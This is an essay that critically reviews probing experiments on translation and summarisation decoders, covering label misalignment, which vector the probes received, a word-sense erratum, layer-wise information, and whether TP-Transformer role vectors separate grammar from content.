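An easy safeguard would be to test for the identity of the word just read, as Chen and colleagues did, as well as for its tag. If the labels are meant to belong to that word but the probe can't identify it, the alignment is probably wrong.

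### Does the output layer choose the next word?

The revised paper also says that the next-word scores are low because the decoder's vector mainly contains information about the current word and the output layer does most of the next-word prediction.

This can't be literally true, because the output layer uses the same table of weights for every sentence. It can convert information into word probabilities, but it can't add any about the sentence being translated. If the model expects a verb at one step and a noun at another, the vectors that enter the output layer must already differ. A small probe may miss the difference, since a single tag can cover thousands of words with quite different weights. In that case, the probe's limits would explain the result.

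There is another possibility, which is that the probe never received the vector that enters the output layer. Lecture slides from UT Austin show how a recurrent decoder computes its word probabilities with and without attention:

without attention: p = softmax(W hᵢ)

with attention: p = softmax(W [cᵢ ; hᵢ])

Here hᵢ is the decoder's hidden state, cᵢ is an attention-weighted sum of the encoder's vectors, and the semicolon means the two are joined end to end. In this design, the model computes cᵢ after hᵢ, so a probe that receives only hᵢ misses much of what the model uses to choose the word. Suppose a model is translating "Officers in Lisbon arrested a pilot" and has just produced the word for "Lisbon". The hidden state may make a verb fairly likely, but attention to "arrested" would make it much more likely.

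The descriptions of the experiments don't make clear which vector the probe received. In the code documentation for *Analyzing Neural MT Representations*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues say that the user selects a hidden layer by number, with layer 2 as the default, but not whether the source information has been merged into that layer's vector. The equations in the 2019 follow-up include the weighted sum as an input to the decoder but don't show where inside the decoder it enters.

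The scores suggest that the probe received the hidden state before the merger. Without attention, the original Arabic score rose from 43.93% to 50.38%, although the translations became much worse, with BLEU falling from 13.4 to 5.0. The rise is easier to explain if the vector did not include the attended source words, because without attention the hidden state is the output layer's only input and has to contain everything the model uses to predict the next word.

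Dalvi and colleagues provide better evidence. They gave the probe the decoder's vector joined to the encoder vector of the source word that received the most attention.

| Vectors given to the probe | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder state | 44.55 | 36.35 |
| Most attended encoder vector | 43.43 | 36.36 |
| Both | 60.34 | 48.64 |

The two vectors were about equally useful and contained rather different information. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that a word and its translation often share grammatical properties, since nouns tend to be translated as nouns. They interpreted the scores as measuring information about the current word. If the labels were one word late, the combined score is a better estimate of how much information the whole model has when it predicts the next tag. It is still only an estimate, because the model uses a weighted sum of all the source words.

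A recurrent decoder's hidden state has some access to the source, because the decoder normally starts from the encoder's final state and many designs feed the result of attention back into the next step. But the state may well lack the source information needed for the next word. The recurrent scores are therefore a poor guide to Transformers, where every decoder layer attends to the source before it passes its vector on.

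### Adding grammar to the training

Dalvi and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the decoder needed help, and tried three ways of teaching it morphology.

- *Joint generation.* They appended the sequence of tags to each target sentence, so that the model had to write the translation first and its tags afterwards.
- *Joint-data learning.* They used every source sentence twice, with a marker at the beginning that told the model whether to produce words or tags.
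- *Multi-task learning.* They gave the decoder two output layers, for the word and for its tag, and shared everything below.

In multi-task learning, training maximises a weighted sum of two log probabilities over all sentences:

L = (1 − λ) Σ log P(t | s) + λ Σ log P(m | s)

The source sentence is s, its translation is t, and the tag sequence is m. The model learns only to translate when λ is 0 and only to tag when λ is 1. Translations were best at λ = 0.2.

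Multi-task learning worked best overall, followed closely by joint-data learning, while joint generation made translations worse. The two successful methods raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.6 points, with the largest gain from English to German. Tag accuracy improved by up to 3%. Gains were smaller from German to English, perhaps because English has fewer word endings to learn.

The BLEU gains don't depend on how the probe's labels were aligned, so the doubts about the original scores don't apply to them. But they are weak evidence that the decoder lacked grammatical information, because an extra training signal can improve a model that already has plenty. Multi-task learning changes the decoder's weights to make the tag of the word it is about to produce easier to predict, whereas a probe tests whether ordinary translation training has this effect by itself.

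### An error in a study of word senses

The other correction concerns ambiguous words. German "Schlange" can mean a snake or a queue, so a translator has to choose. In 2019, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre tested where a translation model contains the information for this choice. They trained a classifier to predict whether a possible translation had the correct sense, using one vector from the model's processing of the ambiguous noun and another for the translation.

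In their first results, the decoder's states were better than the encoder's for this task in recurrent models but worse in Transformers. After publication, the researchers discovered a bug in the code that generated the decoder states. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre give new scores, as percentages of correct answers, in *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*.

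| Vector for the ambiguous noun | Recurrent, German–English | Transformer, German–English | Recurrent, German–French | Transformer, German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector without context | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Encoder | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Decoder, original | 97.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
| Decoder, corrected | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

The Transformer decoder's error rate for German–English fell from 8.8% to 1.7%, and the difference between architectures disappeared. The bug had hardly affected the recurrent models. In both kinds of model, the decoder now does slightly better than the encoder. The erratum doesn't describe the bug any further or mention a shift by one word, so there is no reason to assume it was the same mistake as in the part-of-speech experiments.

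Tang and colleagues withdrew the claim about architectures but kept their main conclusion, that the encoder does most of the disambiguation. The corrected results support this conclusion. In the German–English Transformer, the classifier scores 34 points higher with encoder states than with context-free word vectors, and only about one point higher still with decoder states. There is little room for a larger gain above 97%, but the encoder had already supplied nearly everything the classifier needed.

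Before the correction, the paper had suggested that decoder states also have to contain the information needed to pick a word from the entire vocabulary, which might confuse the classifier. Both this explanation and the argument that attention leaves the decoder little room for grammar were reasonable accounts of low scores that researchers later replaced with much higher ones. A low probe score is especially hard to interpret because a fault anywhere in the experiment can produce it, whereas a high score on held-out data at least shows that the vectors and labels are related.

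### Source and target information by layer

The experiments described so far all tested for labels. In *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead tested how much of the source and target text can be recovered from a decoder's vectors. They still repeat the finding that decoders learn considerably less morphology than encoders when they describe earlier work, but their own experiment doesn't depend on it.

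They trained six-layer Transformers to translate from English into German, French and Chinese, on between 4.5 and 35.5 million sentence pairs. They then froze each model and took the vectors after attention to earlier output, after attention to the source, and at the end of each layer. Their probe was itself a one-layer Transformer decoder. It received the whole sequence of vectors H from one of these places and had to reproduce a text x, word by word. Its score is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct words:

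score(x | H) = Σ −log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, H)

A lower score means that the text is easier to recover. Here x is the English sentence for the source score and the translation for the target score. For the target, Yang and colleagues added a mask so that the probe could not simply copy words the decoder had already received as input, so the score reflects how well the probe can predict words still to come.

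Measured at the end of each layer, target information kept increasing up to the top layer. Source information increased through the lower layers but dropped in the highest one. The rise in target information agrees with what Voita and colleagues and Lys and colleagues found in language models. The fall in source information needs more explanation, since a translation model presumably shouldn't lose information about the sentence it is translating.

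Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in the decoder's attention to the source. For every target word and layer, they picked the source word with the most attention and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. They also measured how much of the source the layers had covered so far:

C≤ᵢ = |A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵢ| / N

Aᵢ is the set of source words that layer i matched with at least one target word, and N is the number of words in the source sentence. In the lower layers, coverage grew quickly but the matches were poor. The matches then improved and were best at layer 5, where the error rate was below 0.4. The change came at around layer 4 for German and layer 3 for Chinese, about where the source information from attention also began to fall. Decoders with 4 or 12 layers behaved similarly.

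The lower layers seem to collect information from much of the source sentence, while the upper layers concentrate on the word to be translated next. Suppose the decoder is translating "Officers in Lisbon arrested a pilot" into German and has written "Polizisten in Lissabon". In the lower layers, it might draw on both "arrested" and "pilot". In the upper layers, it mainly needs "arrested" to produce the next word, "verhafteten". The decoder's vector can then lose information about the pilot without affecting that word, and the decoder can recover the information later because the encoder's vectors remain available at every step.

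The decoder needs information about its earlier output to find the right source word. When Yang and colleagues removed attention to earlier output and retrained the English–German model, the alignment error rose from 0.37 to 0.54 and BLEU fell from 27.5 to 22.8. Removing the feed-forward step did far less damage, lowering BLEU by 0.2 for German and 0.3 for French and raising it by 0.9 for Chinese. The decoder apparently does most of its combining of source and target information when it adds the result of attention to its existing vector.

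These probes are much more powerful than a linear classifier. They were trained on the same millions of sentences as the translator and received the earlier words of the text they had to reproduce, so they could predict many words from what they had learned about the language. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how much information a vector contains. Comparisons between layers are safer, because the probe had the same design and advantages each time.

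The poor matches in the lower layers may also have a second cause. In Chen and colleagues' German–English decoder, a middle layer attended best to the source of the word just read. If Yang and colleagues compared each layer's attention with the source of the next word, as is usual, they would have counted such a layer as badly aligned. Some of what looks like a broad collection of context could then be accurate attention to the source of the word just read.

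## What does a summariser's decoder encode about the next word?

The translation studies did not make clear which word their labels described or which vector their probes received. Jiang and colleagues tested a summariser's decoder specifically for information about a word it had not yet read. They wanted to show the advantages of a new design, the TP-Transformer, and used an ordinary Transformer as the baseline. The baseline's results are of wider interest because most other summarisers are much more like it than like the TP-Transformer.

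### The summariser and its mistakes

The baseline has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 60,506,880 parameters. Jiang and colleagues trained it from scratch on XSum, without the now usual pretraining on a much larger collection of text. Any grammatical information in its vectors therefore comes from BBC articles and their opening sentences.

With a beam of four, the model scores 34.5 on ROUGE-1, while the best-matching sentence from each article would score about 30. But the model's summaries can be badly wrong. One article reports that police in Nottinghamshire will start recording misogynistic incidents as hate crimes. In the model's summary, women who commit misogyny "are to be asked to take part in an anti-Semitic conference". The conference in the article was about women's safety.

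The grammar of this summary is fine apart from an earlier clash of tenses. If a probe predicts a noun just before "conference", the prediction counts as correct, however absurd the sentence is. The experiment tests for information about the model's own next word, regardless of whether the summary is accurate about the article.

The model can also produce correct facts that are missing from the article. Jiang and colleagues found this in 21 of the 71 hand-checked examples whose reference summary contained such facts. For example, models they tested gave a person's full name where the article had only the surname, and added a politician's party. They attribute this to memory, since the training data contained each such fact at least once. So when a decoder state indicates that a person's name is coming, that information may be from the article or from the model's weights.

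### Labelling the summaries

No dataset existed for probing a summariser's decoder, so Jiang and colleagues made one with automatic tools. They took the parts of speech, dependency labels and entity types from Stanford CoreNLP, a widely used package for analysing text, and the semantic roles from a version of BERT in the AllenNLP toolkit.

They trained the probes on the reference summaries from XSum's training set. The summary of the plane accident near Lisbon, for example, begins "A man and a child have been killed" and ends "on a beach in Portugal". Its 21 words provide 21 examples for the part-of-speech probe but only one for the entity probe, because "Portugal" is its only name. One semantic-role example pairs "killed" with "A man and a child". The correct label is ARG1, the patient, even though the phrase comes before the verb. The probe has a good chance of getting this right because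 the decoder has read "have been" by the time it computes the state for "killed", although "have been" could also continue with "visiting".

For testing, they had the summariser write its own summaries of development-set articles, which it hadn't seen in training, and ran the same tools on those summaries. If one summary is "Officers in Lisbon arrested a pilot", the part-of-speech probe has to label "arrested" from decoder state 4 alone, and the entity probe has to label "Lisbon" from state 3. The dependency probe gets states 4 and 6 to label "pilot" as the object of "arrested". The role probe also gets state 5, because its span is "a pilot".

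Jiang and colleagues took each of these states after attention and the residual connection but before the feed-forward step, so they aren't quite the layers' outputs. Even at layer 6, the feed-forward step still has to run before the model calculates the final scores. That step works on each vector separately, so it can't bring in anything from the article or from earlier words, but it may make existing information easier for a small probe to read.

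The description is unclear about which of the two attention operations in each decoder layer comes before the probe. Presumably it is the later one, attention to the source. If it were the earlier one, the vector at layer 1 would contain nothing from the article.

### Words and tokens

The tools label words, but the decoder may produce a word in several pieces. Jiang and colleagues don't name their tokeniser, but it was probably the one used by T5, the model by Raffel and colleagues whose design they followed. A Transformer with this design and these dimensions has 44,057,344 parameters outside its table of token vectors. That leaves 16,449,536 of their model's parameters for the table, which is exactly 32,128 vectors of 512 numbers each. T5's table also has 32,128 entries, many of which are pieces of words.

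Tokenisers are most likely to split rare words, many of which are names. If a tokeniser splits "Caparica", the site of the plane accident, into "Cap" and "arica", only the state before "Cap" encodes a prediction about the whole name.

Tenney and colleagues handled split words by matching the two versions of a sentence character by character and extending each label to all the pieces of its word. Jiang and colleagues define the span for a part of speech as a single token and don't discuss split words. If they used the same method, their part-of-speech and entity scores mix real forecasts with cases where the decoder had already produced part of the word. The effect is probably modest for parts of speech, because most words in a summary are common, but could be considerable for names.

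### Two descriptions of one probe

It is also uncertain how powerful the probe was. In the main text, Jiang and colleagues describe it as a "span convolution" layer followed by a two-layer classifier, and cite Tenney and colleagues' design, but in the appendix they write that they added one linear layer.

For vectors of 512 numbers, the first step of Tenney and colleagues' probe, which shrinks them to 256, has 131,328 trainable parameters for each span, over five times as many as an entire linear probe for 48 part-of-speech tags. The same score from the larger probe would therefore be weaker evidence about what is easy to read from the decoder's states.

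The design matters most for pairs of words. If a linear probe receives two vectors, a and b, its score for a label is

score = w₁ · a + w₂ · b + c

The linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each vector. State 6 may raise the score for "object" because a noun is coming, and state 4 may raise it because that state came just before a verb. The probe can't add anything extra for the combination of the two, but a classifier with a hidden layer can.

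The appendix can't be complete. "Officers in Lisbon" has three decoder states and "arrested" has one, so the probe has to reduce a span to a single vector before a linear layer can process it. Perhaps Jiang and colleagues used a simple average of the states.

The word "convolution" raises a more serious question, because a convolution combines each vector with its neighbours, as in Tenney and colleagues' control with a two-word window. This would ruin the test on a decoder. A probe meant to predict the tag of "arrested" from state 4 would also receive state 5, which the decoder computes after reading "arrested". The description alone doesn't rule this out, but the scores make it very unlikely.

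### The scores

These are the F1 scores that Jiang and colleagues report for the ordinary Transformer.

| Layer | Part of speech | Dependency label | Semantic role | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 68.6 | 87.1 | 79.6 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 70.7 | 87.4 | 78.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 77.7 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 73.3 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 73.3 |

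The paper gives every score for this model twice, to match the format of its TP-Transformer results. The two copies agree except for part of speech at layer 3, where one is 68.6 and the other 68.3. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't change the pattern.

If the probe had received a neighbouring state, or if the labels had been one word off, as they seem to have been in the translation experiments, the probe would only have had to recognise a word that the decoder had already read. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a decoder's vectors keep the word just read at every layer, and Tenney and colleagues got part-of-speech scores of 86 to 90 from context-free word vectors. A probe with access to the labelled word should therefore have scored somewhere near 90 at layer 1, but the actual score is 58.4.

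The summariser's part-of-speech score rises at every layer, which is also what one would expect if the labels belong to the next word. In Belinkov and colleagues' translation decoders, by contrast, the scores for the word just read mostly fell towards the top layer.

So it seems safe to treat 73.3 as a forecasting score, except for the split words. It is much higher than the score of about 54% that the recurrent translation decoders reached for the next English word. The Transformer's attention to the source at every layer may explain some of the difference. But the two figures don't fairly compare the architectures, because the translation probes predicted words in human translations of talks, while these probes predicted words that the model itself had chosen.

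If the model chose its words greedily, the layer 6 state determines the next word, so a score of 73.3 is low for this layer, and the shortfall comes from the probe, its training or the labels. With beam search, the state would not determine every word. Jiang and colleagues used beam search for the summaries they showed to human judges, but they don't say how the model chose words for the probing data. Either way, 73.3 is best read as a minimum for how well a probe could predict the next tag from the layer 6 vector.

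### Why two scores climb to the top

Probe scores for part of speech and entity type rise at every layer, by 14.9 and 13.6 points in total. Both labels describe only the next word or name, and the way the model calculates its probabilities is a reason to expect this rise.

The model scores each possible word v by taking the dot product of its vector e_v with the decoder's final vector y. Suppose the vectors of all past-tense verbs have a part c in common, and each verb also has a part d_v of its own. Then the score of each verb is

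e_v · y = c · y + d_v · y

If a past-tense verb is likely, the model can raise the scores of "arrested", "detained" and "seized" together by making c · y large. A linear probe can use the same direction c to predict the tag VBD. The vectors for city names could also have a common part, which would help a probe predict a location. The real vectors are surely less tidy. But training pushes the top of the decoder towards vectors that separate likely words from unlikely ones, and likely words often belong to the same class. Training does not directly push the lower layers to do this.

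The score for dependency labels rises by 9.3 points to a peak of 87.4 at layer 4, then drops to 85.0 and recovers to 86.1. The semantic-role score changes little, peaking at 79.6 in layer 3, and is 0.1 points lower at layer 6 than at layer 1.

One reason is that a better forecast helps these probes less, since the words already written often indicate the relation. For example, "arrested a" indicates that an object is coming. This explains a high starting score and a small gain, but not why the dependency score falls.

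The fall may occur because the upper layers focus on the next word. To produce "pilot", the model has to determine that "arrested" still lacks an object and that the object should be a person. Once it has narrowed the choice to a few singular nouns, it no longer needs the reason for the choice. "Pilot" has the same vocabulary entry whether it is a subject or an object, so the upper layers can lose some information about the relation without making the next word less likely. A similar explanation would apply to Yang and colleagues' finding that source information falls in the top layer of a translation decoder.

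Tenney and colleagues provide some independent evidence on the upper layers. They tested GPT and the smaller BERT with two probes, one that received the top layer's vector joined to the word's context-free vector and another that received a weighted mixture of all the layers.

| Property | GPT, top layer | GPT, all layers | BERT, top layer | BERT, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.9 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
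| Entity type | 92.9 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Dependency label | 92.1 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 95.1 |
| Semantic role | 86.0 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 91.3 |

Access to the middle layers made almost no difference for parts of speech and entity types, but it added 2 to 4 points for dependency labels and semantic roles. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the most relevant information is in the middle layers, and cite earlier work suggesting that top layers specialise too much in predicting the next word. This supports the explanation for dependency labels and roles, but does little to explain why the other two scores rise in a summariser, because GPT and BERT had already read the words being labelled.

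The summariser's drop at layer 5 is harder to explain, because the score partly recovers at layer 6 when it should have kept falling. The TP-Transformer's dependency score also peaks at layer 4 but falls steadily afterwards, which suggests that the peak is real and the partial recovery may be an accident of one experiment. Jiang and colleagues don't report margins of error or repeated runs. For the same four properties, Tenney and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals were at most about half a point either way, with between 13,000 and 212,000 test labels. If the summariser's test set was of similar size, a drop of 2.4 points is too large to come from the choice of test sentences, though retraining the probe might shift the scores further. The semantic-role score changes by at most 1.0 point from layer to layer, and I would not read much into the individual changes.

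A flat total could also hide changes in opposite directions. In Tenney and colleagues' data, 69% of the semantic roles are core roles such as agent and patient, which depend closely on grammar. The others include purpose and cause, which depend more on meaning. For example, "on Friday" gives a time and "on a beach" gives a place, so the decoder has to predict the noun to tell them apart. The upper layers might therefore improve on such phrases while losing some information about agents and patients. A breakdown by role would settle this, but Jiang and colleagues give only the totals.

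### Does the decoder gradually decide?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the part-of-speech scores that the vectors are "gradually deciding the POS tag of the next word" as the computation moves up through the layers. The scores do show that the next tag becomes easier to predict from the decoder's vector, but it is less clear whether the process is gradual.

Each score is an average over all the words in the test set, so it could rise smoothly even if each word's tag became predictable suddenly, at a single layer. If the F1 scores are treated as percentages of correct answers, then out of 100 words, the tags of 58 could be predictable from layer 1, another seven from layer 2, three more from layer 3, and so on up to layer 6. After "arrested a", a noun might be clearly the most likely next word from layer 1, while the choice between "arrested" and "have" after "Officers in Lisbon" might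 stay open until layer 5. Researchers would have to follow individual words through the layers to find out whether their tags become predictable suddenly or gradually.

Almost half of the rise, 7.0 of the 14.9 points, comes between layers 1 and 2, and only 0.8 comes between layers 5 and 6. Entity type has an even larger early jump, of 7.9 points. If the scores do track a decision, the model has made much of that decision by layer 2.

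The word "deciding" also implies that the model uses this information to choose the word, which a probe's score can't establish.

### Comparing the four tasks

At layer 6, the dependency score is 86.1 and the part-of-speech score is 73.3. This difference does not mean that the decoder has more information about the next word's grammatical relations than about its part of speech.

Probes of BERT score higher on parts of speech than on dependency labels, because BERT's input includes the word itself, which usually indicates its part of speech. The summariser's decoder hasn't received the word yet, so the part-of-speech probe loses its most useful information, while the probes for tasks with two spans lose much less. The ranking therefore differs from BERT's mostly because of which words each probe could use.

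Even equal scores can mean different things. Part of speech and entity type both reach 73.3 at layer 6, but there are many more part-of-speech tags than common types of name. Jiang and colleagues don't report how common each label is, but suppose, for illustration, that the most common tag covers 15% of words and the most common entity type covers 50% of names. Always guessing the most common label would then score 15 for part of speech and 50 for entity type. The decoder's vector would close 69% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score for part of speech, but only 47% for entity type.

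### What the missing baselines could change

The lack of baselines also makes the part-of-speech score of 58.4 at layer 1 difficult to interpret. English word order is regular enough that a probe given only the context-free vector of the last word could do fairly well too. After "a", it would predict a noun or an adjective, and after "in", it might predict a determiner or a proper noun. If such a probe scored 50, layer 1 would add little information beyond the last word, and the later rise of 14.9 points would be the more interesting result.

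A stronger baseline would use all the earlier words of the summary but not the article. It would help distinguish what the decoder can infer from English grammar and what it needs the article for. This could make a large difference for entity types. The words "Officers in" already suggest a location, but when a summary begins with a name, there are no earlier words, so any information about the name's type must come from the article or from general habits of BBC summaries. Jiang and colleagues published their code and models, so other researchers could add both baselines without training a new summariser.

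### Human summaries for training, model summaries for testing

Training the probes on journalists' sentences and testing them on the model's own has an unknown net effect on the scores. It probably lowers them where the model's habits differ from the journalists'. But greedy decoding and beam search favour words the model gives a high probability, so the model's own summaries should be easier to predict from its states than a journalist's, which would raise the scores.

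The two sets also differ because the probes' training sentences come from the same pairs of articles and summaries that Jiang and colleagues used to train the summariser. The model may have partly memorised these pairs, in which case its states would contain unusually clear information about the next word. On new articles, that information would be less clear, and a probe that had learned to rely on the clear cases might do worse. Training the probes on summaries that the model had generated for a separate set of articles would have avoided both problems.

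The automatic labels can also be wrong, particularly for faulty sentences. The summary about misogyny contains the words "Women who commit misogyny and harassed a woman". A tagger could label "harassed" as a past-tense verb that clashes with "commit", or as a participle, and neither label is obviously correct. In such cases, the probe's score depends on whether its prediction matches the label the tagger chose.

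None of this should much affect comparisons between layers, because the six probes for each task use the same sentences and labels. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model's probes use that model's own summaries, and some summaries are easier to predict than others. If one model begins half its summaries with "A man has been", its probe gets several easy words each time and can score higher even if the model's vectors contain no more grammatical information than another model's.

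## Does giving each token a separate role vector separate grammar from content?

At every layer, the TP-Transformer of Jiang and colleagues gives each token a role vector, meant to carry its grammatical position, and a filler vector, meant to carry its content. If this separated the two, a researcher could read the next word's grammar from the role vector and its meaning from the filler vector. In their results, the filler vector is the better source for both, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that the separation works.

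### The number 985 as roles and fillers

"TP" stands for tensor product. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the summarisation paper, proposed tensor product representations in 1990 as a way to store a structure in vectors. A structure has positions, called roles, and contents, called fillers. In the example that Jiang and colleagues use, the number 985 has three roles, the ones, tens and hundreds places, and its fillers are digits:

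985 = r(ones) ⊗ f(5) + r(tens) ⊗ f(8) + r(hundreds) ⊗ f(9)

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table of numbers. The representation of 985 is the sum of three such tables.

The multiplication preserves the order of the digits. If a network only added up the digit vectors, 985 and 589 would have the same sum. For a two-digit example, suppose each filler is the digit itself and the role vectors are (1, 0) for ones and (1, 1) for tens. Then 85 becomes 5 × (1, 0) + 8 × (1, 1) = (13, 8), while 58 becomes 8 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (13, 5).

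The digits can also be recovered. For each role, one needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For tens this is (0, 1), which turns (13, 8) into 8. For ones it is (1, −1), which gives 13 − 8 = 5. This step is called unbinding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the general case as

(Σ fᵢ rᵢᵀ) uⱼ = fⱼ

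where uⱼ is the unbinding vector for role j. Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding uses only multiplication and addition, so a linear probe can do it.

In a sentence, the fillers could be words and the roles could be positions such as "subject" and "object". But listing all the roles a language needs is hard, so a summariser has to learn its own.

### The first TP-Transformer

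Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues built the original TP-Transformer to solve mathematics problems (*Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, 2019). They built it because they thought ordinary attention could confuse nested structures such as (a/b)/(c/d).

Suppose that in one layer, token a collects information from b, and c from d, as in (a/b)/(c/d). In the next layer, another token collects equally from a and c. In a simplified network with only attention, that token receives the sum of the contributions from a, b, c and d. The sum would be the same for (a/d)/(c/b), where a collects from d and c from b. In the TP-Transformer, a and c each multiply what they collect by a separate role vector, so the two structures give different sums. A full Transformer has other ways to avoid the confusion, such as using several attention heads.

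The tensor product of two vectors with 64 numbers each has 4,096 numbers, which made training too computationally demanding. Schlag and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of this 64-by-64 table, which is the same as multiplying the two vectors number by number (the Hadamard product, written ⊙). This still distinguishes a/b from b/a, but exact unbinding no longer works in general, because a summed vector of 64 numbers can't determine two arbitrary vectors of 64 numbers each.

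The new model solved 81.9% of test problems of the kinds it had trained on, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary Transformer. On problems that went beyond the training range, it solved 54.7% and the Transformer solved 53.3%. The new model had more parameters, so the researchers also trained a version of it slightly smaller than the Transformer. This version still did better than the Transformer on the first test, with 80.5%, but did worse on the second, with 52.0%.

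To see what the roles had come to represent, they also sorted one head's role vectors for 128 arithmetic problems into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into separate clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the clusters were swapped in the second fraction, which matches how one flips that fraction to turn the division into a multiplication.

### Choosing a role from a list of fifty

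In the mathematics model, the layer computed the role vector from its input, and the result could be any vector. Jiang and colleagues instead made their model choose the role vector from a learned list, based on the filler. The calculation has three steps.

1. The filler F is the output of attention added to the vector that entered the attention step. It corresponds to the vector they probed in the ordinary Transformer.
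2. Each of eight heads computes 50 scores from F, turns them into weights, and takes the weighted average of 50 learned role vectors with 64 numbers each: Rʰ = softmax(F Wʰ) r. Joined end to end, the eight results form the role vector R, which has 512 numbers, as many as F.
3. The model combines the two: output = R ⊙ F + F.

The 50 role vectors start random, and training adjusts them only to improve the summaries. Nothing in training specifies that a role should represent a noun or an object.

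The TP-Transformer has 3,751,200 more parameters than the ordinary model. This is exactly the number that 18 separate lists with their scoring weights would require, one for each of the six encoder layers and two for each of the six decoder layers. A decoder layer therefore chooses roles twice, once after attention to earlier output and once after attention to the source.

In more than 90% of cases, a head gave over 0.98 of its weight to a single role vector. Each head therefore usually picks one of 50 options, and the eight heads together allow 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, combinations for a token. Jiang and colleagues take these sharp choices as a sign that the roles hold syntax, since grammar has fairly few categories and meaning varies more finely. But 39 trillion combinations are enough to give every word in the vocabulary its own code, so the restriction doesn't keep content out of the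 roles. The sharp choices may also have a simpler cause. The model scales every role vector to length 1, and the average of two unrelated ones has a length of only about 0.71, so a head gets the full effect of a role only by choosing just one.

A role probably has little effect on the output. The third step can be rewritten as F ⊙ (1 + R), so each number in the filler is multiplied by one plus the matching number in the role. In a role vector of length 1 with 64 numbers, a typical number is about 1/8 in size, so binding raises or lowers a typical number in the filler by roughly an eighth. Each token also has only one filler and one role at each step, so the output, unlike the representation of 985, is not a sum over several positions.

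### What the probes found

Jiang and colleagues ran the same four probes on the role vector, the filler vector and the combined output. These are the F1 scores at layer 6.

| Property of the next word or phrase | Role | Filler | Combined | Ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Dependency label | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Semantic role | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
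| Entity type | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

The role vector's scores change with depth in different ways.

| Layer | Part of speech | Dependency label | Semantic role | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 59.9 | 73.8 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 64.8 | 72.9 | 44.7 |
| 6 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

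Between layers 5 and 6, the part-of-speech score rises by 2.6 points while the other three scores fall. The choice of role seems to become more closely tied to the next word's class just before the model produces that word. This fits the top layers' general tendency to concentrate on the next word.

The combined vector scores 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the filler on part of speech at every layer. For the other properties, combining makes little difference or lowers the score, most clearly for entity type at layer 6, where it falls by 2.3 points. On average the probe did better without the role, but the role could still help with some names. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its syntactic information can help because, for example, "Chanel" is more likely to be a person as the subject of "wears" than as its object.

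The combined vector outperforms the ordinary Transformer most at layer 5, by 2.6 points on dependency labels and 3.4 on entity types. At layer 6, it leads by 0.5 points on each. Differences this small may come from the summaries, because each model's probes used the summaries that model wrote.

### Do roles hold grammar and fillers hold meaning?

If grammar and content were separate, roles should do well on syntactic properties and poorly on entity types, and fillers should do the reverse. Fillers do not fit this pattern, since they beat roles on all four properties at all six layers. Their lead is 17 to 21 points for part of speech and 21 to 26 points for dependency labels.

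The design makes a clean separation impossible anyway. The model calculates R from F, so everything the role contains is already in the filler.

Each head's choice of role is also easy to read from the filler. The head calculates a score for each role from F, just as a linear probe would, and picks the highest, so a linear probe with the same weights could recover the choice. Each head resembles a probe with 50 classes that was trained to improve summaries rather than to predict a researcher's labels.

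The filler carries more than content, because it includes the vector that entered the attention step, and that vector was already built from earlier fillers and roles. Even if the first role choice in a layer isolated some grammar, the binding would mix that grammar back into the filler used for the second choice.

The claim would be better supported if training had moved some of the prediction of grammar into the roles, making grammar harder to read from the fillers than from an ordinary Transformer. Jiang and colleagues report this effect for part of speech. The table shows the filler's score minus the ordinary Transformer's.

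| Layer | Part of speech | Dependency label | Semantic role | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| 4 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| 6 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +2.8 |

The fillers lose part-of-speech accuracy only in layers 1 to 3. They also gain a little on entity types there, so the early layers weakly show the expected division between grammar and content. In layers 4 to 6, the fillers score higher than the ordinary Transformer on everything, including part of speech, even though the roles' part-of-speech scores are highest in those layers. If the roles were taking over part-of-speech information from the fillers, the fillers' loss should be greatest where the roles are most informative.

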